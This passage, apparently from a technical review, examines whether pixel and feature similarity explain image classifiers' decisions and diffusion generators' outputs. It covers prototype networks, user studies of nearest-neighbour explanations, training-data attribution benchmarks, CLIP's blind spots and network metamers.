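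Yolcu and colleagues' own method replaces the network's final layer with an SVM trained on the same features. The score for a class is a sum of contributions from individual training images. Each contribution is the inner product of the training image's features with those of the image being classified, multiplied by a weight that is zero for most training images. These contributions fully account for the SVM's answer, but only approximately for the original network's. Yolcu and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as its competitors on the tests and needs much less computation.

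Others have adopted the gradient cosine because of its results in the 2020 tests. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses it to score training images, then finds which regions of each image raise or lower the score. This may help when a viewer sees two red, round things and wrongly guesses which property the network used. A highlighted region narrows down what the network used, but it doesn't show whether the region's colour or shape mattered.

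### Networks that compare patches

A different approach is to build the comparison into the classifier, so that the examples take part in the decision. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, works like this:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each of which describes one patch.
2. The network compares every patch with a set of prototypes, which are feature vectors learned for each class. The score for a patch z and a prototype p is log[(‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)], where ε is a small constant.
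3. It keeps the highest score for each prototype over all the patches.
4. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these numbers.

With ε = 0.0001, a patch scores 9.2 if it matches a prototype exactly, 2.4 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.7 at a distance of 1. Near the end of training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from the training images of its class. A prototype for a bird species might then represent the head of one particular bird, and the network can show that head beside the matching part of the new picture.

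The explanation is faithful in the sense that the class scores are computed from these similarities. But the similarities are based on feature distances, and Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that they can differ from the similarities people see. They trained three ProtoPNets on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species and ran two experiments.

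In the first, they changed each pixel of a photograph by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. Before the change, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterward, it matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still named the species correctly, but its explanation no longer made sense.

In their second experiment, which involved no attacker, they saved the training photographs of 100 species as low-quality JPEGs and left the others unchanged, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. Compressed test photographs of those species matched the network's prototypes strongly, but the scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost identical. The network had partly learned to recognise species by compression artefacts, but the explanation showed only a patch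 of the bird.

They illustrate both effects with selected examples. They call their paper a caution because they still think prototypes are useful. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate. They are more worried about medical scans, where a person is less likely to notice that a match makes no sense.

Later work has answered parts of this criticism. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on such networks from 2019 to 2025 and describe several remedies:

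- showing several patches for each prototype, so that a viewer can work out what they have in common,
- PIP-Net, which learns prototypes closer to human intuition and can decline to answer when nothing matches,
- LucidPPN, which adds colour as an explicit reason for a match,
- asking people to inspect the prototypes and remove those that rely on the background.

None of these fully explains why two patches match. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case in which a network gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that people may find unlike the bird in question. They consider this gap between the network's similarity and human judgments of similarity unresolved. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) discusses criticism of how these networks draw their prototypes on the picture, and a method that can prove how large a change a classifier of this type withstands.

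Comparing patches lowers accuracy somewhat, though newer designs have removed most of the loss. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists results on the 200 bird species for networks that share a starting point. ProtoPNet reached 81.1% and PIP-Net 82.0%, against 85.8% for an ordinary classifier. A vote among the 20 nearest training images by cosine similarity of features reached 85.5%, and the best prototype network reached 87.0%.

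Their own system uses whole training images in the decision. It takes the ordinary classifier's ten most probable species and fetches the nearest training image from each. A second network estimates whether that image and the new one show the same species, and the system multiplies the classifier's probability by this estimate. For example, a species with a probability of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.2 scores 0.10, and loses to one with 0.3 and 0.9, which scores 0.27. This raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The retrieved images explain the change in ranking, but not the classifier's original probabilities.

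### Do similar images help people?

The tests above use labels only to approximate whether people find an explanation plausible. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and said whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that influenced the classifier's decision. Others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, by L2 distance between features in the last convolutional layer.

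A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. One group judged ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of ordinary things, and the other judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
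|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neighbours helped participants most on ImageNet and hurt them on dogs. In one ImageNet case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so participants could see the mistake. Few people know 120 breeds of dog, and when the classifier chose the wrong breed, the neighbours often showed dogs that looked almost identical to the right one.

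The harm on dogs came from the adversarial photographs. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbours were right 82.9% of the time. That was the best result of any group, and slightly better than the 81.1% for a rule that accepted the classifier's label whenever its confidence was at least 50%.

Eleven machine-learning researchers did a smaller version of the ImageNet task. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7% accuracy, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. With so few people the size of the gap is uncertain, but neighbours also led to higher accuracy than heatmaps in the main study.

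Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether neighbours help people predict a classifier's errors. They showed 149 people, recruited online, 60 images in three blocks of 20. The classifier sorted pictures into baseball and other subjects, and participants predicted its answer for each picture before learning what it was. From the second block on, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours.

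| Correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| With neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The gain is statistically clear, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block, so always predicting that it would be right would have scored 14. People with neighbours only just beat that score by the end, and people without them never reached it. Neighbours helped when most of them belonged to the class the classifier chose, and misled people otherwise. The researchers had selected pictures whose neighbours were often of the other class, which made the task harder than an ordinary search would be.

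The researchers also compressed the 4,096 features to a two-dimensional map and took the closest points on it as neighbours. Such a map can't preserve all the distances between the original vectors, so some of the pictures shown may not have been near neighbours in the classifier's features.

Participants also gave their own view of whether each picture was about baseball. The group without neighbours was right about 98% of the time throughout. The group with neighbours started at 98.9% and fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. On one picture, only 56% of people with neighbours named the right class, against 99% of those without. The neighbours seem to have shifted what people saw towards the classifier's errors.

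### When neighbours make a wrong answer look right

Searching only within the predicted class guarantees that the examples support the prediction, even when it is wrong. If a classifier mistakes one species of tern for another, the search returns the most similar photographs of the wrong species, which may look very much like the bird being classified. The explanation passes the same-class test perfectly but hides the error. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw such examples accepted 81.5% of a bird classifier's wrong answers.

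One study tested showing neighbours from several classes instead of one. Sixty people each judged 30 bird photographs, drawn from a pool in which the classifier had labelled half the images correctly. Thirty-three people saw the five nearest images from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw the nearest image from each of the five most probable species.

| Examples shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgements correct |
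|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five probable species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

When people saw examples from only one species, they accepted more than three quarters of the classifier's errors. When they also saw examples from other species, they caught more than twice the share of errors, but they still accepted about half and rejected more of the correct answers. The extra examples partly serve as what Poché and colleagues call a natural counterfactual, the closest training image that the model classifies differently.

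Which display is better depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong half the time by design, but on the full set of test photographs it is right 88.6% of the time. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates on the full set, those who saw one species would judge about 83% of the answers correctly, and those who saw five species about 76%. Accepting every answer would give 88.6%. By the same calculation, showing five species leads to more correct judgements only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 29% of photographs. People might behave differently if errors were rare, and this comparison counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. Where a missed error does much more harm than a needless check, as in medical diagnosis, showing several classes could still be better at a much lower error rate.

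## Do similar training images account for what an image generator produces?

Artists who want credit for a generated picture, and developers who want to know where an unwanted one came from, need to find the training images that caused it. The usual shortcut is to search the training set for similar images. Data attribution methods can be used to test this shortcut. They score every training image by its effect on an output, and researchers check the scores by retraining the generator on different images.

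Most of this research concerns diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. In training, such a model receives mixtures of a training image z and random noise ε,

x = a·z + s·ε

where a and s set the proportions and a² + s² = 1. The model learns to predict the noise in each mixture. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Its loss on a given picture is the average squared error of its predictions when researchers add noise to that picture. The loss is usually lower for pictures like those in the training set.

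### Checking the scores by retraining

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) measures how well a method's scores predict the effect of changing the training set. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, applied it to diffusion models, and Zhao and colleagues followed their procedure:

1. Draw 64 random subsets of the training set, each containing half of the images.
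2. Train three generators from scratch on each subset, with different random seeds to average out chance. This takes 192 models.
3. Measure the loss of each subset's models on the picture of interest, and average it over the three.
4. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the images in it.
5. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measurement, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

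Suppose a training set has only four images, with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for some picture. The scores of the first and second images add up to 8, the first and third to 6, the second and fourth to 3, and the third and fourth to 1. A model trained on a pair with a higher sum should have a lower loss on the picture. If the measured losses are 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.20, the two middle pairs are in the wrong order. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (1 + 1) / (4 × 15) = 0.8, so the LDS is 80%.

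Scores on real generators are far lower because each of the thousands of training images has a tiny effect, and some of the variation between models comes from chance in training. The sum in step 4 also assumes that the images' effects add up, which fails when the training set contains near-copies of a picture.

A second objection, from Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, is that a change in loss need not mean a change in the generated picture. Counterfactual removal tests directly for a change in the picture. Researchers delete the training images that a method ranks highest, retrain the generator, and generate again from the same starting noise. Liu and colleagues report that models retrained after random deletions produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise, so a large change suggests that the deleted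 images mattered. Because the old and new pictures line up pixel by pixel unless the deletion has altered them, pixel distance is a reasonable measure of the change.

### Whole images, patches and gradients

Zhao and colleagues compared attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and on 5,000 CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives the average LDS over 1,000 real images left out of the generator's training and 1,000 images it generated.

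| Method | CIFAR-10, unseen | CIFAR-10, generated | CelebA, unseen | CelebA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image pixels, cosine | 2.71% | 2.61% | 6.16% | 4.38% |
| CLIP features, cosine | 3.39% | 1.69% | 10.92% | 3.03% |
| Loss gradients, cosine | 0.66% | 0.58% | 3.65% | 3.86% |
| TRAK | 2.93% | 2.20% | 11.28% | 7.02% |
| Pixel matching of small patches | 11.81% | 7.41% | 16.89% | 13.92% |
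| D-TRAK | 14.69% | 11.05% | 22.83% | 16.84% |

CLIP did better than whole-image pixels on unseen photographs but worse on generated pictures, which are the ones people want to attribute. The same happened on a third collection, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and horses, where pixels scored 5.44% on generated pictures and CLIP scored 4.01%. The margins of error overlap on CelebA and almost touch on the other two collections, so pixels' lead is small. Both measures do poorly at identifying the images the generator learned from.

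The gradient cosine, which Hanawa and colleagues recommended for explaining classifiers, did worst in three of the four columns. The two TRAK methods also use gradients, but they correct for how the gradients vary together across the training set, much as the matrix H does in the influence function. TRAK takes the gradient of the loss, while D-TRAK takes the gradient of the squared size of the network's output. Zheng and colleagues call this choice theoretically unjustified and say they can't satisfactorily explain why it works better.

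On the cars and horses, D-TRAK's LDS for unseen images rose from 24.8% when averaging over 10 noise levels to 32.4% with 1,000. Zhao and colleagues report 26.8% for D-TRAK on the same collection, close to the result with 10 levels, so the gap between patches and the best use of gradients may be wider than the table shows.

The patch method compares pixels by squared distance and does not use the generator. It scores about three times as high as comparing whole images pixel by pixel on generated pictures from both collections.

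### The ideal denoiser is a pixel search

The explanation begins with the fact that squared error rewards guessing the average of the possible answers. For a noisy picture x, the possible answers are the training images, and each counts in proportion to how likely it is that adding noise to it would give x. Zhao and colleagues write this weight as

W(zₙ | x) = exp(−‖x − a·zₙ‖² / 2s²) / Σₘ exp(−‖x − a·zₘ‖² / 2s²)

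This is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The numbers here are squared pixel distances between the noisy picture and each training image, scaled by a. The best estimate of the clean picture is the weighted average of all the training images, Σ W(zₙ | x) zₙ.

If three training images are at squared distances of 2, 3 and 6, and the noise variance s² is 0.5, then 2s² = 1. The exponentials are e⁻² ≈ 0.135, e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 and e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.002, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. If the noise variance falls to 0.05 at the same distances, the exponents become −20, −30 and −60, and the nearest image has more than 99.99% of the weight.

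As the noise disappears, the ideal denoiser's output approaches the nearest training image by pixel distance. A generator with the lowest possible training loss would therefore only reproduce its training set. Generators that make new pictures must differ from this ideal in some useful way.

### Patches that can come from anywhere

Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli proposed such a difference in 2024. In their theory, which Zhao and colleagues build on, the denoiser has two limits. It sees only a small neighbourhood around each pixel, and it applies the same rule at every position. Both are true of a simple convolutional network with small filters. The best denoiser with these limits uses the weights

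W(u | x_ℓ) = exp(−‖x_ℓ − a·u‖² / 2s²) / Σᵥ exp(−‖x_ℓ − a·v‖² / 2s²)

Here x_ℓ is the square patch of the noisy picture around position ℓ, and u and v are patches of the same size from any position in any training image. The estimate for the pixel at ℓ is the weighted average of the centre pixels of the training patches. Neighbouring parts of a generated picture can therefore draw on different training images, which can produce a picture that is not in the training set.

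The formula is almost unchanged, but the effect on shifted content is large. Suppose the query is the row of pixels (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) and there are two training rows. One is blank, and the other, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1), has the same bump three places to the right. For simplicity, we ignore the noise and the scaling by a, and keep 2s² = 1.

- Comparing whole rows, the squared distance is 6 to the blank row and 12 to the shifted one. The blank row has e⁶ ≈ 403 times the weight of the shifted row.
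- Comparing patches of three pixels, the patch (1, 2, 1) has an exact match in the shifted row, at distance 0. Any blank patch is at distance 6, so now the shifted row's patch has 403 times the weight of a blank one.

To turn these weights into an attribution score, Zhao and colleagues add noise to the generated picture and compute the weights of all training patches at every position in it. For each training image, they sum the 100 largest weights at each position, add these sums across positions, and average the totals over five noise levels. They also mix in the same calculation at half the resolution. The method can show which parts of a training image matched which parts of the picture.

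Each 32 by 32 pixel picture needs about 52 billion patch comparisons at each noise level, because it has 1,024 patches and CIFAR-10 has about 51 million. The researchers sped this up by expanding the squared distance into lengths and inner products, and using each patch as a convolutional filter that computes its inner products with every patch of a training image in one pass.

The best patch size depended on the noise level. On the cars and horses, patches 5 to 9 pixels wide gave the highest LDS at low noise. At medium noise, larger patches did better, presumably because it is hard to identify an image from a few noisy pixels. At high noise, no patch size worked well.

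This suggests that L2 distance is informative about a generator when it compares local patches that can move. But the patch method also adds noise and a softmax, so the local comparison may not explain all of the gain over whole-image pixels. The method's settings were chosen by LDS on unseen images, so the figures for generated pictures are the fairer test.

The generators were also two sizes of one mostly convolutional design, so they suited the theory. It is an open question whether patches would do as well for Stable Diffusion, which works on compressed images and follows text prompts. The method also can't explain why two models trained on the same images produce different pictures, because it gives both models the same scores.

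### Removing the top-ranked images

Zhao and colleagues also ran the removal test on 60 generated pictures from each of the two smaller collections. For each picture, they deleted the 1,000 highest-ranked images, a fifth of the training set, and retrained the generator.

| Images removed according to | Cars and horses, median pixel distance | CelebA, median pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 6.68 | 10.30 |
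| D-TRAK | 7.68 | 13.18 |
| Patch matching | 8.43 | 14.38 |

A larger distance between the original and regenerated pictures means that the removed images mattered more. Patch matching beat D-TRAK on this measure, although its LDS was lower. Measured by CLIP similarity, D-TRAK's removals changed the pictures slightly more, with similarities of 0.91 and 0.93 against 0.92 and 0.94 for patch matching. A method that selects images by their pixels may have an advantage when the outcome is also measured in pixels.

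In one example, the generator still produced a car after the images that CLIP had ranked highest were removed from its training set. When the images selected by the patch method or D-TRAK were removed instead, it produced something between a car and a horse.

### When CLIP similarity is competitive

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in September 2026 with a stricter comparison. For a fixed set of generated pictures, they removed the top 2% of training images for each picture, all at once, and retrained. They also removed the same number at random. Their score is the probability that a picture changes more after the targeted removal than after the random one, so 0.5 means a method does no better than chance. They measured the changes with SSIM, SSCD, LPIPS and CLIP, and averaged the results over six runs.

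| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO features | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

DAS is a gradient method that followed D-TRAK. MUCS fine-tunes the generator to forget the picture, then finds the training images whose loss changed most. TID, the researchers' own method, uses gradients to estimate how much removing a training image would change the generator's predictions for noisy versions of the picture.

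On CIFAR-10 and the paintings, choosing similar images worked only slightly better than choosing random ones. On MS-COCO, choosing by CLIP or DINO similarity worked as well as D-TRAK and DAS. The MS-COCO generator received each caption as a CLIP vector, which may partly explain why images with similar CLIP features contributed to the same outputs.

The results also depend on how the change in the generated image is measured. On MS-COCO, DINO (0.811) and CLIP (0.799) outperformed even TID (0.788) when the change was measured with CLIP. With SSIM, they scored 0.683 and 0.648, below TID's 0.773. Removing photographs of similar things seems to change what a picture shows more reliably than how it is laid out.

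Liu and colleagues adapted the older gradient methods to a different kind of diffusion model from the one their inventors used, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, TID's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.783 when the lengths of the gradients counted, which also caused problems for the inner-product measures for classifiers. The score fell from 0.835 to 0.758 when the two images being compared had different random noise.

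CLIP similarity also does fairly well when the question is about groups of images. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, retrained a CIFAR-10 generator ten times, each time without one class. For 2,048 generated pictures, they found the class whose absence most reduced the model's ability to account for the picture, using a standard lower bound on its probability. They then checked how often each method named the same class:

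- CLIP similarity, averaged over the images in each class, did so for 66.2% of pictures.
- D-TRAK scores, combined over each class, did so for 60.9%, and DAS for 71.6%.
- Their own method, GUDA, did so for 72.7%. It fine-tunes the full model to forget one class instead of retraining without it.

CLIP took less than a minute for all the pictures, GUDA about two hours and full retraining about 208 hours. The ten classes look very different, and averaging over 5,000 images per class probably cancels many errors about individual images.

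The question was harder to answer for 16 artistic styles in a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, where the prompts described the styles without naming them. CLIP identified the right style for 33.8% of pictures and GUDA for 45.6%, compared with about 6% for random guessing. A method that ranks single images by unlearning the generated picture was right for only 4.7%, so methods for single images don't always work for groups.

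### When it fails altogether

Similarity is least useful for deciding who deserves credit for a generator's overall quality. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) treated classes, artists and fashion brands as contributors and computed an LDS over subsets of them, measuring the whole model's output instead of its loss on one picture. A negative LDS means the method's ranking of the subsets was closer to backwards than to correct.

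One test used a generator trained on 20 classes of small photographs and two standard quality measures, Inception score and FID. CLIP similarity, averaged over each contributor's images, had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of −21% for Inception score and 20% for FID. Using each contributor's most similar image instead of the average changed these to 20% and −18%. The LDS of pixel similarity also changed sign from one data set or way of combining scores to another. A contributor's images can resemble the generator's output and make that output either better or worse, so there is no reason to expect a consistent sign.

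Their own method reached 80% and 51%. It estimates each contributor's Shapley value, the average change in quality when that contributor's images are added to those of a random group of other contributors. To avoid retraining for each group, it generates pictures from the existing model using only that group's labels or prompts, and measures the quality of the resulting mix of pictures.

### Features tuned on images with known sources

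Attribution research lacks examples where the source of a picture is known for certain. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) created such examples by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a single photograph of an object, or on a small set of images in one style, then generating pictures of that object or in that style. They fine-tuned more than 18,000 models this way. To test a feature space, they mixed the source images with a million random images from the generator's original training data and measured what share of the source images a search in that space returned in its top ten.

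DINO features found 55.3% of the sources for objects, and CLIP features found 34.2%. Both found about 20% for styles. All of these results are far above chance, about 0.001%. SSCD, which works well for finding copies, did worse than DINO and CLIP, as did a network designed to describe artistic style. Stable Diffusion's internal features found 27.9% of the object sources, so using the generator's own features didn't help by itself.

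However, the test favors similarity-based methods. The researchers removed object categories where the fine-tuned models did not reproduce the source faithfully, so the remaining sources do resemble the output. They also acknowledge that images from the original training still influence the generated pictures, though the test counts those images as wrong answers.

They then trained a simple linear transformation of each network's features to bring generated pictures closer to their sources. In a smaller experiment, this raised DINO's average over objects and styles from 37.6% to 40.6%, and CLIP's from 27.1% to 36.3%. For comparison, they repeated the training with pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion, using automatic captions of real photographs as prompts. The photographs had not influenced these pictures through fine-tuning, but training on the pairs still raised DINO to 39.3%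 and CLIP to 35.9%. Nearly all of CLIP's gain and more than half of DINO's therefore came from learning to match photographs with generated pictures of the same content, rather than from learning which photographs had influenced a picture.

Liu and colleagues train on estimates of influence instead. Their second method, TIDE, is a small network that turns the generator's internal activity into a vector of as few as 768 numbers. It is trained so that cosine similarity between these vectors ranks images as TID does. TIDE scored 0.858 on CIFAR-10, 0.850 on the paintings and 0.748 on MS-COCO, well ahead of CLIP and DINO on the first two and slightly ahead on the third. It can attribute a picture in milliseconds, less time than the generator takes to make it.

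Searching with TIDE works as it does with CLIP, by comparing the cosine similarity of stored vectors. But TIDE is trained to place a generated image's vector close to those of the training images that influenced it, whether or not they look alike. Its vectors apply only to the generator and training set it learned from, so each new generator needs its own vectors.

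## When does feature similarity mislead?

Feature distance shares some faults with pixel distance, including hubs and, to a lesser degree, sensitivity to one-pixel shifts. It also has its own faults, because training determines what a feature vector records. Two images can be close because their vectors leave out a difference that matters, or far apart because of a change people can't see.

### Details that the features leave out

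CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and few captions mention which way a dog is facing. Photographs of a dog facing left and a dog facing right can therefore have almost the same vector. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large photograph collections for such cases. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of the pairs, such as whether the dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

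The differences fell into nine types, including orientation, count, position, viewpoint and written text. To test CLIP-like models directly, the researchers collected 15 pairs of each type and wrote a short description of each image. A model passed a pair if it matched both images to the right descriptions. Guessing independently for each image would pass 25% of the time.

| Model | Weights, in millions | Pairs matched |
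|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 428 | 19.3% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 428 | 20.0% |
| EVA02 | 5,045 | 33.3% |
| SigLIP | 877 | 37.8% |
| DFN | 986 | 39.3% |

Larger models and more training data helped with only two of the nine types, colour and the state of an object. No model passed more than 26.7% of the orientation pairs.

*un²CLIP* (2025) points out that the researchers chose pairs that confused the original CLIP, so its low score is weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary pictures. Newer models may do better partly because nobody chose the pairs to confuse them. The researchers also used DINOv2 to detect the differences between paired images, so they could not find details that both CLIP and DINOv2 leave out.

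Sometimes the network encodes a detail but the comparison discards it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, tested whether the cosine similarity between an image and a caption distinguishes "left of" from "right of". CLIP chose the right caption 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. Without changing the network, they then compared each word with the vectors of the image's small squares. If the squares that match "cat" are centred 30% of the way across the picture and those that match "dog" 70%, the cat is on the left. This rule recovered much of the missing information about direction. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) found that the image networks inside several vision-language models record an object's angle accurately. A search that compares squares may therefore detect differences that are lost when each picture is reduced to one vector.

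Measures that compare images position by position can also miss a small detail, because they average over the whole picture. If two photographs of a clock differ only in the hands, and the hands cover 1% of the frame, the other 99% pulls the average distance towards zero. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ in one detail, which changes the answer to a question. The pairs are close by all three measures reported, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.95, SSIM of 0.86 and LPIPS distance of 0.14, but people reliably see the difference.

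### Do newer models do better?

Many vision-language models process images with CLIP or a similar network. Tong and colleagues found that two such models tended to fail on the same types of image pairs as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Even the best model they tested in 2024 scored more than 50 points below people.

That gap has since narrowed. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, report that GPT-5 answered 87.7% of the questions correctly and got both questions right in 77.3% of the pairs. Among smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both right in 47.3% of the pairs, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so in 20.7%.

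*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a harder test, which shows that judging what changed can be very different from judging similarity. Each problem has four views of a room, three of the same room and one after an edit such as moving, turning or removing an object. In one example, two views show a basketball, a third leaves the ball's place outside the frame, and the fourth shows that place empty. Only the fourth view contradicts the others, but a search for the least similar picture could easily choose the third.

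People found the edited view in 83.3% of 1,000 questions. The best vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, found it in 39.7%. The other five scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which can happen because models tend to pick unchanged views like the third one. Astra Pro found 92.1% of the edits that swapped two objects but only 7.2% of those that rotated one. People found 76.0% of the rotations.

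### Repairing CLIP's features

The rule that found the CLIP-blind pairs suggests a check for image search, in which a close CLIP match is accepted only if DINOv2 also puts the two images close together. Tong and colleagues tried combining the two networks inside a vision-language model. When they added the networks' features together, raising DINOv2's share to 75% improved the model's answers about visual detail but made it worse at following instructions. Alternating the two networks' vectors for the squares of the picture improved the answers without making the model worse at following instructions.

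Others retrain CLIP itself. un²CLIP trains it with feedback from an image generator, *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) pulls its features towards DINOv2's, and *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports gains for six CLIP models. All three measure success on the nine types of pair, which contain only 135 pairs in total. One pair is worth 6.67 points within a type, so the score for a single type means little (*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, 2026). Even over all the pairs, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 4 points, and many differences between methods are no larger than that.

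### Images that only the network treats as the same

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the last hidden layer of many networks has about 2,000. If such a network were linear, the images sharing any one feature vector would fill a space of more than 148,000 dimensions. Real networks aren't linear, but they also map very different images to nearly the same vector. Two images that produce identical activity at one layer also do so at every later layer, so each layer keeps the invariances of the layers before it and can add more.

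Feather and colleagues started from noise and made synthetic images, called model metamers, whose features at a chosen network layer matched those of a photograph. Metamers matched at an early layer looked much like the photograph. In all ten networks they first tested, people recognised the metamers less well at each later layer, and at close to chance by the last. They separately tested networks that had learned without labels, by matching different crops of the same picture. Metamers from these networks failed in the same way as those from networks trained on class labels, so labels aren't the cause.

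People could usually recognise a network's metamers if other networks could too, which suggests that much of the unwanted invariance is specific to individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested this by generating images to match several networks at once, switching between networks every few steps. With a suitable procedure, the images looked natural and recognisable even when matched at late layers. Two images are therefore less likely to be close by accident if they are close under several independently trained networks.

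A search through ordinary photographs will almost never return a metamer, because someone has to construct one. The risk is greater when a program changes an image to reduce a feature distance, as developers do when they train image generators and restoration software. The program can find an image that scores well because the network is invariant to differences that should count.

### SUSS, a measure with chosen invariances

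Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) motivate their Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS) by arguing that a network trained to classify objects learns to ignore some small changes in position and texture that people notice, and that nobody knows exactly which ones. In one test, they started from distorted copies of a picture and adjusted the pixels to reduce the LPIPS distance to the original. The final distance was as low as for changes that people can't see, but artefacts clouded the pictures.

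SUSS builds in a chosen set of invariances instead:

1. The researchers make 25 slightly altered copies of each ImageNet photograph, with small shifts, rotations, changes of scale and changes of colour. The changes range from tiny to just noticeable.
2. A network learns to predict, from the original alone, a normal distribution that covers these copies. It does so separately for brightness at three resolutions and for colour.
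3. The score for a second image is its log-probability under these distributions, added up with weights fitted to people's judgements.

The part of the log-probability that depends on the second image y is

−½ (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

where μ is the predicted average and Σ records how the pixels vary together in the altered copies. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Brightening both by 1 gives (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≈ 1.05. Brightening one and darkening the other by 1 gives 20, because the copies almost never do that. Squared pixel distance is 2 in both cases.

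SUSS is easier to inspect than LPIPS because it compares pixels through one linear transformation per image, and a user can display which differences counted. But it agrees only modestly with people. On the 2018 patches from Zhang and colleagues, SUSS scored 60.5% without tuning on people's choices and 64.3% with tuning. LPIPS scored 68.6%, and peak signal-to-noise ratio, which ranks images of the same size exactly as pixel L2 does, scored 62.9%.

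SUSS did better when Seidler and colleagues tested whether measures give similar scores to distortions that people judge equally bad. It was the most consistent for changes of colour, compression, brightness and position, but much less consistent than LPIPS for sharpening and contrast. Its score also changes when the two images are swapped. This does little harm when one image is a fixed target, but it complicates a search.

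### Changes that people can hardly see

A network can also react strongly to a change that is almost invisible. For example, a feature might be a weighted sum of N pixel values, where every weight is either +1/√N or −1/√N. If each pixel randomly goes up or down by ε, most of the changes cancel, and the feature typically changes by about ε. If an attacker instead raises each pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers the rest by ε, all the changes add up, and the feature changes by ε√N, which is 388 times as much for a 224-by-224 colour image.

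The effect occurs in a real network. Koh and Liang altered training photographs in ways that barely changed the pixels but greatly changed the images' Inception features.

Sjögren and colleagues think this is rarely a problem outside malicious attacks. That seems right for someone searching their own photographs, because such changes have to be designed for a particular network. The problem matters more for software that checks uploads for copied or banned pictures, because the uploader has a reason to cheat.

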